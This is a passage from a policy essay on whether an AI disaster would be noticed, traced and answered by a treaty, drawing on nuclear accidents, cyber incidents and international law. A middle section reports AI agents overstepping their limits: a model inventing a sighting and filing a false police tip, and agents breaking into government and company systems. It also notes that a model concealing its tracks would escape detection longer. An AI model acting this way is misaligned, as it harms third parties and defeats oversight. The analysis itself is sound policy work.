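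The same agency took about the same time to produce binding treaties in 1986 and a voluntary plan in 2011. Having a forum ready evidently helps governments finish quickly, but it does not make them agree to binding commitments.

### The Swiss amendment

One of the plan's twelve areas was the international legal framework. In December 2013, Switzerland tried to strengthen that framework by proposing a new paragraph for the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety. The proposed text, reproduced in the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), would have required states to design and build nuclear plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened anyway, to avoid releases that contaminate land outside the site for a long time. These objectives "shall also be applied to existing plants" to find and make improvements.

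The expensive part of the amendment was applying its objectives to existing plants. Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* reported that more than half of the world's 438 reactors were at least 30 years old. The European Union had already tightened its own rules on upgrading old reactors, so many European governments would have had little more to do. For the United States, Russia and others, the amendment could have required costly new work.

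In spring 2014 two thirds of the treaty's members present and voting agreed to hold a conference on the amendment. The United States then lobbied against the amendment. Dahl reported in *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step* that Russia and Canada had also signalled opposition, although Canada had been among the countries that found the 2011 plan too weak. A senior State Department official compared the proposal to trying to "drop a Ferrari engine into a Volkswagen".

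Opponents argued that an amendment would take years to pass through national parliaments and that some would never approve it, leaving the treaty's members with two sets of rules. In *Remarks by Ambassador-at-Large Grigory Berdennikov* (Berdennikov, 2015), Russia's delegate said he was pleased that the conference had avoided such a split. *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (Nasralla, 2015) reports that some diplomats feared a stricter treaty would put off countries already reluctant to let others examine their safety records. Others objected on grounds of national sovereignty. Hans Wanner, head of the Swiss nuclear regulator, acknowledged the problem of ratification but thought the resistance was mainly political, and said that many countries feared the cost of upgrading old plants. Slow ratification is an objection to almost every treaty, including the two that governments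 adopted in 1986.

Switzerland could have insisted on a vote, and might have won it. *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, published by the Swiss nuclear regulator ENSI, explains why it did not insist. Countries without nuclear plants would have voted for the amendment, and so would those whose laws already contained its requirements, but few of these countries would have had to change anything. Singapore, which has no reactors, told the conference that nuclear accidents "know no boundaries" (Foo, 2015, *Statement by Mr Foo Kok Jwee, Ambassador and Resident Representative of Singapore*). But the United States, China and India could have declined to ratify the amendment, leaving a large share of the world's reactors under the old rules.

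On 9 February 2015, almost four years after Fukushima, the conference concluded that it could not reach consensus on the modest amendment to the existing treaty. It unanimously adopted another voluntary measure instead, the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety. The declaration sets similar objectives for new plants, and calls for regular assessments of old ones and for improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable". ENSI considers parts of it more specific than the Swiss text. Governments also agreed to report at the treaty's regular review meetings on how they applied the declaration's principles. But the principles are only meant to guide states "as appropriate", and they are not legally binding.

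### Seven conditions

The Option Space compares the three reactor accidents with other events that alerted governments to a danger, including the discovery of the hole in the ozone layer and the COVID-19 pandemic. It proposes five conditions that make an international agreement more likely if they are in place when the crisis comes:

- An existing institution has the expertise and the diplomatic standing to bring states together and draft a text quickly.
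- Attribution is clear, meaning that the evidence of what caused the harm is unambiguous.
- The harm crosses borders and affects several countries directly.
- Political interests are aligned well enough to overcome rivalry between governments.
- Solutions are available that governments can adopt without years of further work.

The nuclear cases suggest two more conditions. The first is an identifiable originating state, a government from whose territory or jurisdiction the harm came. A damaged reactor's location identifies that state, but the source of an AI disaster might not. Investigators might trace the disaster to one company's model and still disagree about whether the responsible state is where the company is based, where its servers are or where the user lives.

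The other condition to add is an obvious gap in the law. In 1986 it was clear that countries had no legal duty to warn their neighbours of a nuclear accident, so negotiators knew what to write. Their job is much harder after a disaster that reveals many connected technical and regulatory failings.

| Condition | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Chernobyl, 1986 | Fukushima, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institution | Yes, the IAEA | Yes, the IAEA | Yes, the IAEA |
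| Clear attribution | Yes | Yes, after Sweden detected the fallout | Yes |
| Harm across borders | None | Yes, across much of Europe | Negligible |
| Aligned political interests | Little demand for a treaty | Yes for notification and assistance, no for mandatory safety standards | Only for voluntary measures |
| Available solutions | No draft treaty | Yes, the guidelines of 1984 and 1985 | Yes, including a one-paragraph amendment from 2013 |
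| Identifiable originating state | Yes, the United States | Yes, the Soviet Union | Yes, Japan |
| Obvious gap in the law | A gap existed, but the accident did not expose it | Yes, no general treaty duty to warn | Mostly filled by the treaties of 1986 and 1994 |
| International outcome | Voluntary IAEA programmes | Two treaties in five months | A voluntary plan in six months and a declaration in 2015 |

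### What three accidents can and cannot prove

The IAEA existed at the time of all three accidents, and in each case governments knew which plant had failed and where it was. An institution, clear attribution and an originating state were therefore not enough to produce a treaty, since Three Mile Island and Fukushima had them too. The accidents don't show whether a treaty could have followed without these conditions, because all three were present each time.

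All four remaining conditions were present at Chernobyl, while at least two were missing at each of the other plants. That pattern would fit equally well if all four were necessary, if only harm across borders mattered, or if only aligned interests mattered. Seven conditions that can each be present or absent make 128 possible combinations, and the three accidents cover only three of them.

Fukushima is also a weaker counterexample than it looks. By 2011 the treaties of 1986 and 1994 had already filled the most obvious gaps in the law. Without them, governments might well have written a notification treaty after Fukushima. Japan had also concealed far less than the Soviet Union did after Chernobyl, and no large power needed a treaty to repair its reputation. Governments that had turned against nuclear power could act at home, as Germany did by deciding to close all its reactors by 2022.

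Comparing individual proposals is more informative than comparing whole accidents. In September 1986 governments accepted a duty to notify but not Austria's mandatory safety standards. The explosion, the fallout, the originating state and the institution handling the proposals were the same in both cases, so they can't explain why one succeeded and the other stalled. The duty to notify succeeded because governments were more willing to accept it and more of its text already existed.

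The Swiss amendment helps to separate those two explanations. Its wording was short and finished, similar requirements already applied in Europe, and a conference met specifically to consider it. It failed because governments with many reactors did not want the obligation. A finished text is therefore not enough if the states that would have to change their behaviour object to it. The comparison is imperfect, since Fukushima had done almost no harm abroad and four years had passed, but it suggests that aligned interests are the most important condition.

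The condition that states' interests align can't predict a treaty if the only evidence for it is that they signed one. It has to be judged on evidence available beforehand, such as how much a proposed duty would burden each government and what its leaders had said in public. Within three weeks of the Chernobyl explosion, the G7 and Gorbachev had both asked for an early warning system, so an observer could have applied this test in May 1986. In 2011, an observer could have seen the United States and China resist compulsory inspections before the Board had adopted anything.

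Two other events that The Option Space discusses suggest that some conditions are less strict than the reactor accidents imply. The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 spread no physical harm across borders. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct communications link in June 1963, and in August, ten months after the crisis, they signed the Limited Test-Ban Treaty with Britain. The three governments settled the treaty's text themselves, without an agency like the IAEA to draft it, but they had been negotiating over a test ban since 1958. The treaty banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, a rare case of rival powers quickly accepting even a partial limit on a technology they were racing to develop.

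Factories in many countries made the chemicals that caused the ozone hole, so no single state was its source. Governments nevertheless adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987, two years after scientists reported the hole. The UN Environment Programme had already done preparatory work, and the chemical company DuPont, which had developed profitable substitutes, had stopped opposing regulation. Here too, the key governments wanted an agreement and had workable terms.

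Aligned interests therefore seem necessary, at least among the governments that would have to carry out the duty. A treaty within a year also seems to require a solution that specialists have largely worked out, since even willing governments would probably run out of time without one. Harm across borders and an obvious gap in the law seem very helpful because they create pressure and make clear what a treaty should say, but the missile crisis suggests that shared fear can substitute for actual harm. An existing institution probably matters more when dozens of countries must agree than when two or three can negotiate directly.

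The comparison can't show how much clear attribution and an identifiable originating state matter. The ozone case suggests that states can agree on a treaty without a single culprit, while the dispute over the origin of COVID-19 suggests that uncertainty about the cause slows them down. This gap in the evidence matters because an AI disaster is more likely to differ from a reactor accident on these two conditions than on most of the others.

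The choice of cases adds to the uncertainty, because The Option Space uses well-documented events that people working on AI governance often cite, not a representative sample of disasters. It describes the conditions as overlapping "messily" and the result as "a rough map of what might matter".

### The argument over the nuclear analogy

Some critics think nuclear history is the wrong place to look for lessons about AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw such lessons and collects the main objections. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is hard to detect. Private companies do much of the AI research, experts and governments disagree about the risks, and AI changes quickly and unpredictably.

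Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, emphasized inspection. Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can detect tiny traces of them. AI has no equivalent ingredient that inspectors could detect, and open-source models make it still harder to contain. Afina and Lewis also argued that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown the world what nuclear weapons could do, while there was no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk. That argument, made in June 2023, has held up less well than the one about inspection. They preferred to draw on the way the United States approves new medicines, or on the UN's scientific panel on climate change.

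Defenders of the analogy accept most of these differences. Hatz replies that nuclear history can be useful even if the two technologies aren't alike. It supplies concepts such as deterrence, which some researchers have adapted to ask whether rival powers might hold back from building superintelligence for fear that others would sabotage the attempt. It also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because governments in the 1940s seriously considered putting nuclear technology under international control. Finally, it offers warnings, such as the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for such control, which failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to make American dominance permanent. A treaty that locked in one country's lead in AI might meet the same response.

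Some of the works in the review argue that governments could carry out inspections by monitoring advanced computer chips, which are physical objects from a few suppliers, instead of trying to find software. Hatz also notes the limits of this approach. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and controlling hardware does little once someone has released a trained model.

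Much of this dispute is about weapons and how to verify limits on them. It matters directly for a treaty limiting AI development, which would do little good if states could cheat unnoticed. It matters less for a notification treaty like the one signed in 1986, which gave no one the power to inspect. The objections about private companies and disagreement over risk apply to both kinds of treaty, since a government might not know what a company's model had done, or might not think it serious enough to report.

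Hatz's defence is also limited, because borrowing a concept or taking a warning from nuclear history requires little similarity, while predicting that an AI disaster will lead to a treaty *as Chernobyl did* requires a good deal. The review itself notes two difficulties with such reasoning: historians can't rerun events to see what would have happened otherwise, and lessons often rest on a single case. The prediction could still hold despite many differences between software and reactors, provided that an AI disaster gave the leading governments similar reasons to agree and the treaty imposed a similarly modest duty.

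## Checking whether an AI disaster would be noticed, traced and felt across borders

Two of the seven conditions concern the harm. Governments must be able to establish what caused it, and a treaty is more likely if several countries are harmed. Both conditions assume that somebody notices the harm. That is a fairly safe assumption after a reactor accident, because any country with a detector can measure fallout, as workers at Forsmark did in 1986. But an AI system's mistake may leave no recognisable trace outside the logs of the company that runs it.

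### Who would notice

In 2026 several AI companies discovered that their agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own, such as browsing the web) had taken unauthorised actions on real websites. None of these incidents was a disaster, but they are the best evidence so far of how long it takes anyone to notice such actions.

The most precisely dated incident is a false murder tip that Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, sent to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, reports that the company had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although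 the page contained no description, and submitted the form. This happened at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, and Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about the incident until Anthropic told them. They then found the tip in their own records, marked as spam, with nothing to show that a machine had written it. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

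In a more serious case, which crossed a border, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines broke into an Australian government portal on 18 June, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). The portal, which belonged to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, held private information, but the agent did not reach anyone's medical records. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that the company learned of the breach in mid-August and told Medicare on 10 September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the only warning had been an email to a general government inbox.

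| Event | When it happened | When those responsible knew | When those affected knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 26 April | 26 April | 28 April, from Swedish instruments | 28 April |
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal, 2026 | 18 June | Mid-August | 10 September, from OpenAI | 23 September |
| Claude's false tip to Philadelphia police, 2026 | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October, from Anthropic | 9 October |

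The Soviet government knew about the Chernobyl accident at once and kept quiet. OpenAI and Anthropic took about two months to find out what their own agents had done, and the people affected depended on the companies to tell them. The news took 84 days to reach Medicare and 81 to reach the Philadelphia police. If a disaster stayed hidden for that long, nearly a quarter of the twelve months allowed for a treaty would pass before any government could ask for one. By the 84th day after Chernobyl, treaty drafting was about to begin in Vienna.

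OpenAI delayed partly by choice. Smalley and Greig report that it needed time to investigate and wanted to give Australia a full account. It now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The 1986 notification treaty addresses this problem by requiring a state to report what it knows immediately and send the rest later. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI promises to work with Australia on how developers and governments should disclose such incidents, but this is one company's offer to one government.

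Outsiders sometimes notice first. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Hugging Face made the attack public five days before OpenAI confirmed its part in it. OpenAI found the Australian breaches only because this attack prompted it to review its agents' earlier activity. But a technology company is better placed than most victims to spot an intruder. Bot Mutiny cites a report that Google's Gemini model guessed its way into three other companies' websites during a test in May, and that Google disclosed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* approached it. Google's conduct suggests that those companies learned far less from their own defences than Hugging Face did.

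A disaster that killed thousands of people would also be harder to overlook than a false tip in a spam folder. But a disaster could start quietly, for example with an agent that steals passwords for months before anyone uses them. Anthropic's review of its more serious hacking incidents found that Claude had never tried to conceal evidence of its actions, so the companies were slow to notice even agents that, as far as anyone can tell, weren't hiding. A model that did hide its tracks would probably go unnoticed for longer.

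Even after a company notices an incident, it decides much of what others learn about it. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each American agency involved, but did not publish the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those reasons are sensible, but withholding the names means that other governments have to rely on Anthropic's judgement that the incidents had "minimal real-world impact". Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a research group that monitors AI systems, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

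### Four possible causes

Suppose an AI agent that helps run a country's power grid disconnects half of it. Everyone would notice, but investigators would still have to find out why the agent did it. There are at least four possible causes, and each requires different evidence.

| Possible cause | What it would mean here | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's behaviour | The agent cut the power although its instructions were clear and forbade it | The model does the same when investigators recreate the situation, even with clearer instructions |
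| The deployer's choices | The grid company let the agent operate switches without limits or human approval | The agent's permissions and instructions, and a rerun in which better ones prevent the failure |
| A user's misuse | An authorised employee told the agent to do it | The employee's account records and the text of the request |
| An attack | An outsider stole a password or hid instructions in data that the agent read | Unfamiliar logins, altered files or the hidden text itself |

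The causes can easily overlap. In Philadelphia, the model made up a sighting of a suspect, which is a fault in its behaviour. But Anthropic had also given it access to the live internet. Its instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't forbid submitting forms in general, so a tip form was arguably allowed. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, but says this view may change with further analysis. A grid failure involving several companies would leave much more room for interpretation than this single web form did.

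Investigators can sometimes separate the causes of an AI failure by experiment. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had compromised real organisations' systems while working on hacking exercises. One explanation was that the models mistook the targets for part of a simulation, in which case the fault lay mainly with the people who set up the exercises. So Anthropic altered the transcript of one incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and tested Claude Mythos 5 again. The model still attacked, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm, so a faulty set-up was not the whole explanation. In this respect an AI failure could be easier to explain than Chernobyl, because investigators cannot rerun a reactor explosion.

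The experiment requires a record of what happened and the exact version of the model involved. Anthropic had both, and published the transcript so that others could build on the analysis. With an open-weight model, anyone can repeat the test, but its maker keeps no logs of what other people do with it. If the person who ran the model has wiped the machine, there may be no record left to use.

Tracing AI agents to their developer can be difficult. In September 2026 Transluce announced that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. Canada found no sign that they had succeeded, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026). Transluce had seen similar tactics from agents that it had traced to OpenAI, but The Jerusalem Post's *AI agents targeted Canadian government website in failed hack attempt* quotes Transluce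 as saying, "We do not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI." Such an uncertain attribution would be a weak basis for one government to accuse another country's industry of causing a disaster.

### When governments dispute the cause

The states concerned also have to accept the attribution, and the best evidence about an AI disaster will often belong to someone with a stake in the answer. The developer and the deployer would each rather blame the other. Chinese officials may distrust an American developer's logs, and American officials would have the same doubts about a Chinese company's. In 1986 nobody had to trust the Soviet government to know that a Soviet reactor had leaked, because Sweden and its neighbours had their own measurements.

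COVID-19 shows how hard it is to trace a disaster when the important evidence stays inside one country. Scientists identified the virus within weeks, but governments still disagree about whether it first reached people from an infected animal or through a laboratory accident in Wuhan. In June 2025 the World Health Organization's expert group judged that the available evidence favoured an animal source, but it could not rule out a laboratory leak. China had not given the group hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients or the information it wanted about the Wuhan laboratories.

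Governments agreed to negotiate the Pandemic Agreement only in December 2021 and adopted it in May 2025 at the World Health Assembly, where the WHO's member states vote. The United States had announced that it was leaving the WHO and took no part, so the agreement would fail the twelve-month test even if the test had no deadline.

The agreement does not bind anyone yet, although WHO describes it as legally binding. No state can sign it until the Assembly adopts an annex covering the most contentious part, which governments left for later. Under the annex, countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and in return get fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that others develop from them. Governments had meant to finish the annex by May 2026. After two more weeks of talks in November, they committed to having it ready for the Assembly in May 2027,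 according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, spoke of considerable progress on both access and the sharing of benefits, as reported in News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). If governments meet the new date, states will be able to start signing the agreement more than seven years after the emergency began.

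Arguments over how the system should work have held up the annex. Settling the dispute over the virus's origin, which soured relations between the United States and China, would not resolve them. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), an account from Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, lists what negotiators still disagreed about in September. They had not settled which pathogens the system should cover, what a country must do when it detects one, or which laboratories and databases should take part. Some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes.

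COVID-19 is therefore weaker evidence about attribution than it seems. A disputed origin probably makes a treaty about prevention harder to negotiate, because laboratory safety rules address one possible origin and controls on the wildlife trade address another. The dispute matters less for a treaty about sharing information in the next outbreak. The same would be true of an AI disaster. Governments could agree to warn one another about dangerous failures while still arguing about whether the model or the grid company was to blame, as long as they accepted that an AI system was involved.

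### Two software failures that crossed borders

No AI disaster has yet harmed many countries at once, but two failures of ordinary software have. They are a useful comparison because software spreads the same way with or without AI, and a program used in one country is usually used in many others.

WannaCry began to spread on 12 May 2017. It locked the files on Windows computers and demanded payment to unlock them, and could copy itself from machine to machine without anyone clicking on anything. Within two days Europol, the European Union's police agency, had counted victims in at least 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least a third of hospital trusts, and the government later put the cost to the health service at £92 million. Other victims included Russia's interior ministry, Chinese universities and the American delivery company FedEx.

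Within three days of the attack, a Google researcher pointed out code that WannaCry shared with earlier North Korean malware. The American government did not formally blame North Korea until December, seven months after the attack. Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan supported the accusation. North Korea denied it, and neither Russia nor China endorsed it. The accusation was also awkward for the United States, because the attackers had used a hacking tool that its own National Security Agency had developed and then lost. Vladimir Putin had blamed American intelligence within days of the attack.

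The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 was an accident. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent out a faulty update for a program that checks Windows computers for intruders. The program tried to read memory it should not have touched, which crashed the computers. Many crashed again whenever they restarted, so technicians had to repair a large number by hand, even though CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed appointments and some banks could not serve their customers.

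| | WannaCry, 2017 | CrowdStrike outage, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines affected | More than 200,000 | About 8.5 million, by Microsoft's estimate |
| Countries affected | At least 150 | Many, on several continents, but no official count |
| Losses | Estimates from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion | $5.4 billion for large American companies alone, by the insurer Parametrix's estimate |
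| Time to attribution | Seven months to a formal accusation, which North Korea denied | About six hours until CrowdStrike's chief executive publicly confirmed the cause |
| Treaty in response | None | None |

The UN Convention against Cybercrime was not a response to the CrowdStrike outage, although the dates alone could suggest that it was. The General Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024, 158 days after the outage, which is only five days longer than states took after Chernobyl. The United States and China both went along with it. But Russia had started the process in 2019, and negotiators had nearly finished by July 2024. The convention also deals with crimes, and CrowdStrike's mistake was not a crime. The twelve-month test includes the words "in response to it" to exclude coincidences like this.

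WannaCry did not produce a binding agreement either. A UN group of government experts was already discussing how international law applies to cyber operations, but it broke up in June 2017, six weeks after the attack, without agreeing on a report. The experts disagreed about, among other things, when a state may retaliate for a cyberattack. A rule against attacks like WannaCry would also have had to cover the hoarding of hacking tools by governments, which the American, Russian and Chinese intelligence services all have reason to do. The attack made the problem more obvious but did not make these governments more willing to limit themselves.

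The outage needs a different explanation, because nobody disputed its cause and no government had attacked another. It left governments little to negotiate. Everyone affected knew within minutes that something was wrong, so a duty to notify would have added nothing. CrowdStrike admitted its mistake and published a technical explanation in August. Its customers could claim compensation under their contracts or in national courts, and Delta Air Lines sued. A committee of the US Congress questioned a CrowdStrike executive, and Microsoft began changing Windows so that security programs could do less damage. Some of these remedies were slow or incomplete, but none required a treaty.

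The three reactor accidents are consistent with the idea that harm across borders is enough to bring about a treaty. The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 also caused harm across borders and was clearly traced to a company in a known country, but no treaty followed. The comparison is limited because stranded passengers do not frighten governments as fallout does. An AI disaster that killed thousands of people in several countries would put far more pressure on governments than the outage did. But one that mainly stopped businesses from working for a few days would be much like the outage, and would most likely lead to lawsuits rather than a treaty.

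The outage also barely touched China, where few organisations used CrowdStrike. The same could happen with AI. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so if one of their services failed, the direct damage would fall on the United States and the countries that buy from it. Harm that spreads by itself, as WannaCry did, is more likely to reach both the United States and China. An engineered pathogen would be even more likely to reach both, and a financial panic could too.

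### Slow harm

Some of the most serious harm from AI may not come from an event that anyone can date. Suppose a model reads cancer scans in 40 countries, the scans include 20,000 cancers a year, and the model misses 5% more of them than doctors would have. That is 1,000 extra missed cancers a year, or 25 in the average country, and each looks like a mistake a doctor could have made. Over a few years, these misses could kill many more people than the 30 or so who died in the first months after Chernobyl, without giving any health minister a reason to contact another government.

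The same goes for chatbots that gradually worsen some users' mental health, or for officials who come to rely on AI advice until they can no longer judge it. Governments call emergency conferences in response to specific events, and journalists need a place to film. Disasters like these have no date or scene, so there is little to convene a conference about. The twelve-month test can't be applied either, because nobody could say when the twelve months began.

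Mercury poisoning in the Japanese city of Minamata shows how long it can take to trace a harm and agree on a treaty. Doctors officially reported the disease in 1956, and university researchers suspected organic mercury by 1959. The government took until 1968, twelve years after the first report, to accept that waste from a chemical factory was the cause, even though the disease had visible victims in one town. States adopted a global treaty on mercury, named after the city, in 2013. Because the poisoning was local, the 57 years between the report and the treaty should not be blamed entirely on the slowness of the harm.

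The ozone hole is the main exception. Chemicals had been destroying ozone for years without anyone feeling it, but in 1985 scientists published measurements that gave the problem a date and even a picture. A slow AI harm might become urgent in the same way if somebody measured it well. But someone would have to be collecting the figures beforehand, and in the cancer example they would be spread across hospital records in 40 countries.

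### Why an AI disaster might still be easy to trace

One decent reason to doubt much of this pessimism is that computers keep records. More than two months after the event, Anthropic could say what its model wrote on the Philadelphia police form and when. Nobody has a comparable record of the first COVID-19 infection. If a company keeps complete logs and shares them, investigators could reconstruct an AI failure in much finer detail than most industrial accidents.

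Investigators have also used the records to find deliberate misuse. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told CyberScoop how the company had caught a Chinese hacking operation that used Claude. Automated filters flagged suspicious activity, and investigators, helped by Claude, then looked at whole series of requests together, because a single request to look for weaknesses in a network may come from a criminal or from the network's owner. A threat report from Anthropic (2026) describes more cases of people abusing its models between December 2025 and August 2026. These cases are strong evidence that a company can trace misuse of a model on its own servers, but they don't show how much misuse it misses. They also don't apply to open-weight models, which attackers can run where no company is watching.

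Some disasters would also be unmistakable. If four countries lost power for a week, people would know about it without access to a company's logs. The quiet failures on police websites and most of the worries about slow harm would not be relevant to such a case. Hinton has this kind of event in mind when he predicts an AI Chernobyl.

However, the cause of a blackout is not immediately obvious. On 28 April 2025, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds, and people immediately suspected a cyberattack. Seven weeks later, the Spanish government reported that the voltage had risen out of control and that it had found no sign of an attack. Grid operators and power companies then blamed each other. A panel of European experts published its account of the facts in October, more than five months after the blackout, and was still working on its final report. These investigators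 had good measurements, and the countries involved were on friendly terms and belonged to the EU. They would probably not have finished sooner if one of several suspects had been an AI agent from a rival country.

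## Checking which state would answer for a private developer

After investigators trace a disaster to an AI system, governments still have to agree which state should answer for it. In 1986 this was easy, because the Soviet state owned and ran the Chernobyl plant. Private companies build most frontier models, so a government could truthfully say it had neither built nor operated the system that caused the harm.

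### When a state answers for a company

International law makes a state responsible for only some of what its companies do. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The actions of a ministry or an army are attributable to the state. A company's actions normally aren't, unless it exercises governmental powers, acts on the state's instructions or under its control, or does something the state later adopts as its own. A government would therefore be responsible if a developer attacked a foreign network on its orders, but an attack that the developer's AI agent carried out by mistake would not count as the government's own act.

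A state can still break the law by failing to restrain a company. In the classic case, sulphur dioxide from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, Canada, drifted over the border and damaged crops and timber in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held that no state may allow its territory to be used in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the injury is serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. Canada paid $428,000 in all, and the tribunal set limits on the smelter's emissions. But Canada had agreed beforehand to arbitrate and to pay for earlier damage, so the case shows little about how to make an unwilling state pay.

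This is a duty of due diligence, meaning reasonable care. The Commission set it out in a separate set of 2001 articles on preventing harm across borders. A government should require its permission for hazardous activities, have someone assess the risks, and tell other states without delay about an emergency that may affect them. It owes more care when the activity is more dangerous. It must also make reasonable efforts to learn about the risks, so it can't avoid responsibility by not asking. If it does all this and an accident still happens, it has not breached the duty.

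It is less certain that the duty covers AI. The prevention articles never became a treaty, and they apply only to harm through an activity's "physical consequences". They would apply much more clearly to a model that opened a dam than to one that started a bank run. Governments also disagree about whether a general duty of due diligence applies to computer networks. France, Germany and the Netherlands have said it does, but the United States said in 2021 that it had not found enough state practice to support such a duty.

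An analysis on the legal website Just Security takes the broader view, though it says only that international law "arguably" obliges states to exercise care over AI agents developed or deployed on their territory. This duty would cover harm to companies and individuals abroad as well as to foreign governments. Another Just Security article points out that most rules of international law are general enough to fit new technology. The International Court of Justice, for example, has applied the law on the use of force to every kind of weapon. That is a good reason not to wait for a special rule on AI, but it won't persuade a government that denies the general rule exists.

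### One model, four countries

The Trail smelter stood in one place, but suppose a company trains a model in the United States and runs it in data centres in Ireland. A firm in Singapore uses the model to control water treatment plants in Indonesia. The model turns off the chlorine, and 200 people die of cholera. Indonesia could complain about the other three governments, but each would have a defence.

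| State | Connection | Indonesia's complaint | The likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The developer trained the model there | It did not make the developer test the model properly | The model was safe for ordinary uses, and the Singaporean firm gave it control of the chlorine |
| Ireland | The servers are there | It let a dangerous service run on its territory | It had no practical way of knowing what customers did with the servers |
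| Singapore | The firm that deployed the model is there | It did not require a person to approve changes to the water supply | The firm relied on the developer's assurances |

All three could add that Indonesia should have supervised its own waterworks. The Commission's commentary gives priority to the state on whose territory a hazardous activity takes place, but that rule does little to identify the responsible state here, because the training took place in the United States, the computation in Ireland, the decision to deploy in Singapore and the poisoning of the water supply in Indonesia.

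Several states can each be legally responsible for their own failures, so Indonesia would not have to pick one culprit. But it would have difficulty proving that a particular government was careless and that this carelessness contributed to the deaths. It would need the developer's test results, the data centre's logs and the Singaporean firm's contracts, all of which are abroad.

A notification treaty could avoid most of this argument. The 1986 treaty already covers accidents at facilities belonging to companies under a state's jurisdiction or control, and the state must give warning whether or not it was at fault. An AI version could oblige every state connected to the model to pass on what it knows. But if several governments share the duty, each may assume that another has sent the warning, so the treaty would need careful wording.

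### Who would pay

Liability is harder to negotiate than notification, which is partly why the negotiators of 1986 left it out. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) looks at how governments have compensated people for nuclear accidents, vaccine injuries and other harm across borders, and considers which methods might suit AI. Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless, which helps a great deal if nobody can explain why a model failed. A compensation fund could pay for harm that investigators can't trace to one company. Channelling directs every claim to a single party, so victims don't have to work out who in a long supply chain was to blame.

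Nuclear law combines these methods. Under the Paris Convention and a supplementary agreement, victims claim from the plant's operator, whose insurance must cover at least €700 million. The operator's state provides the next €500 million, and the member states together provide €300 million more. A reactor's operator is usually a large company that can afford insurance and controls what happens on the site. A firm that builds a product on someone else's AI model may be a start-up that has neither the money nor the control. Tran thinks it may be nearly infeasible to choose which party should be liable for AI, and worries that if public money backs a compensation scheme, taxpayers will bear the losses while companies keep the profits.

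Tran lists principles instead of designing an institution, because agreement on binding liability looks so unlikely. Tran suggests that a sudden AI catastrophe could create a brief opportunity for legally binding limits on risk, but expects rivalry between the United States and China to make agreement on liability or insurance difficult. If both predictions are right, a quick treaty would probably leave compensation for later, as the Chernobyl treaties did.

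Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that technology executives' warnings require urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. The warnings could also matter in a legal dispute. If the head of a company has said publicly that its technology might cause a catastrophe, the company's home government would struggle to claim afterwards that the catastrophe was unforeseeable.

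Others would start with national courts. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, wants American courts to apply an existing doctrine for unusually dangerous activities such as blasting, which makes whoever carries on the activity pay for the harm even if they were careful. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in current liability for AI agents, especially the liability of the companies that develop the models. Stronger national liability would help victims even without a treaty. It could also reduce the pressure on governments to sign one, since victims who can sue a company depend less on their governments to seek compensation for them.

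### Bhopal and other private disasters

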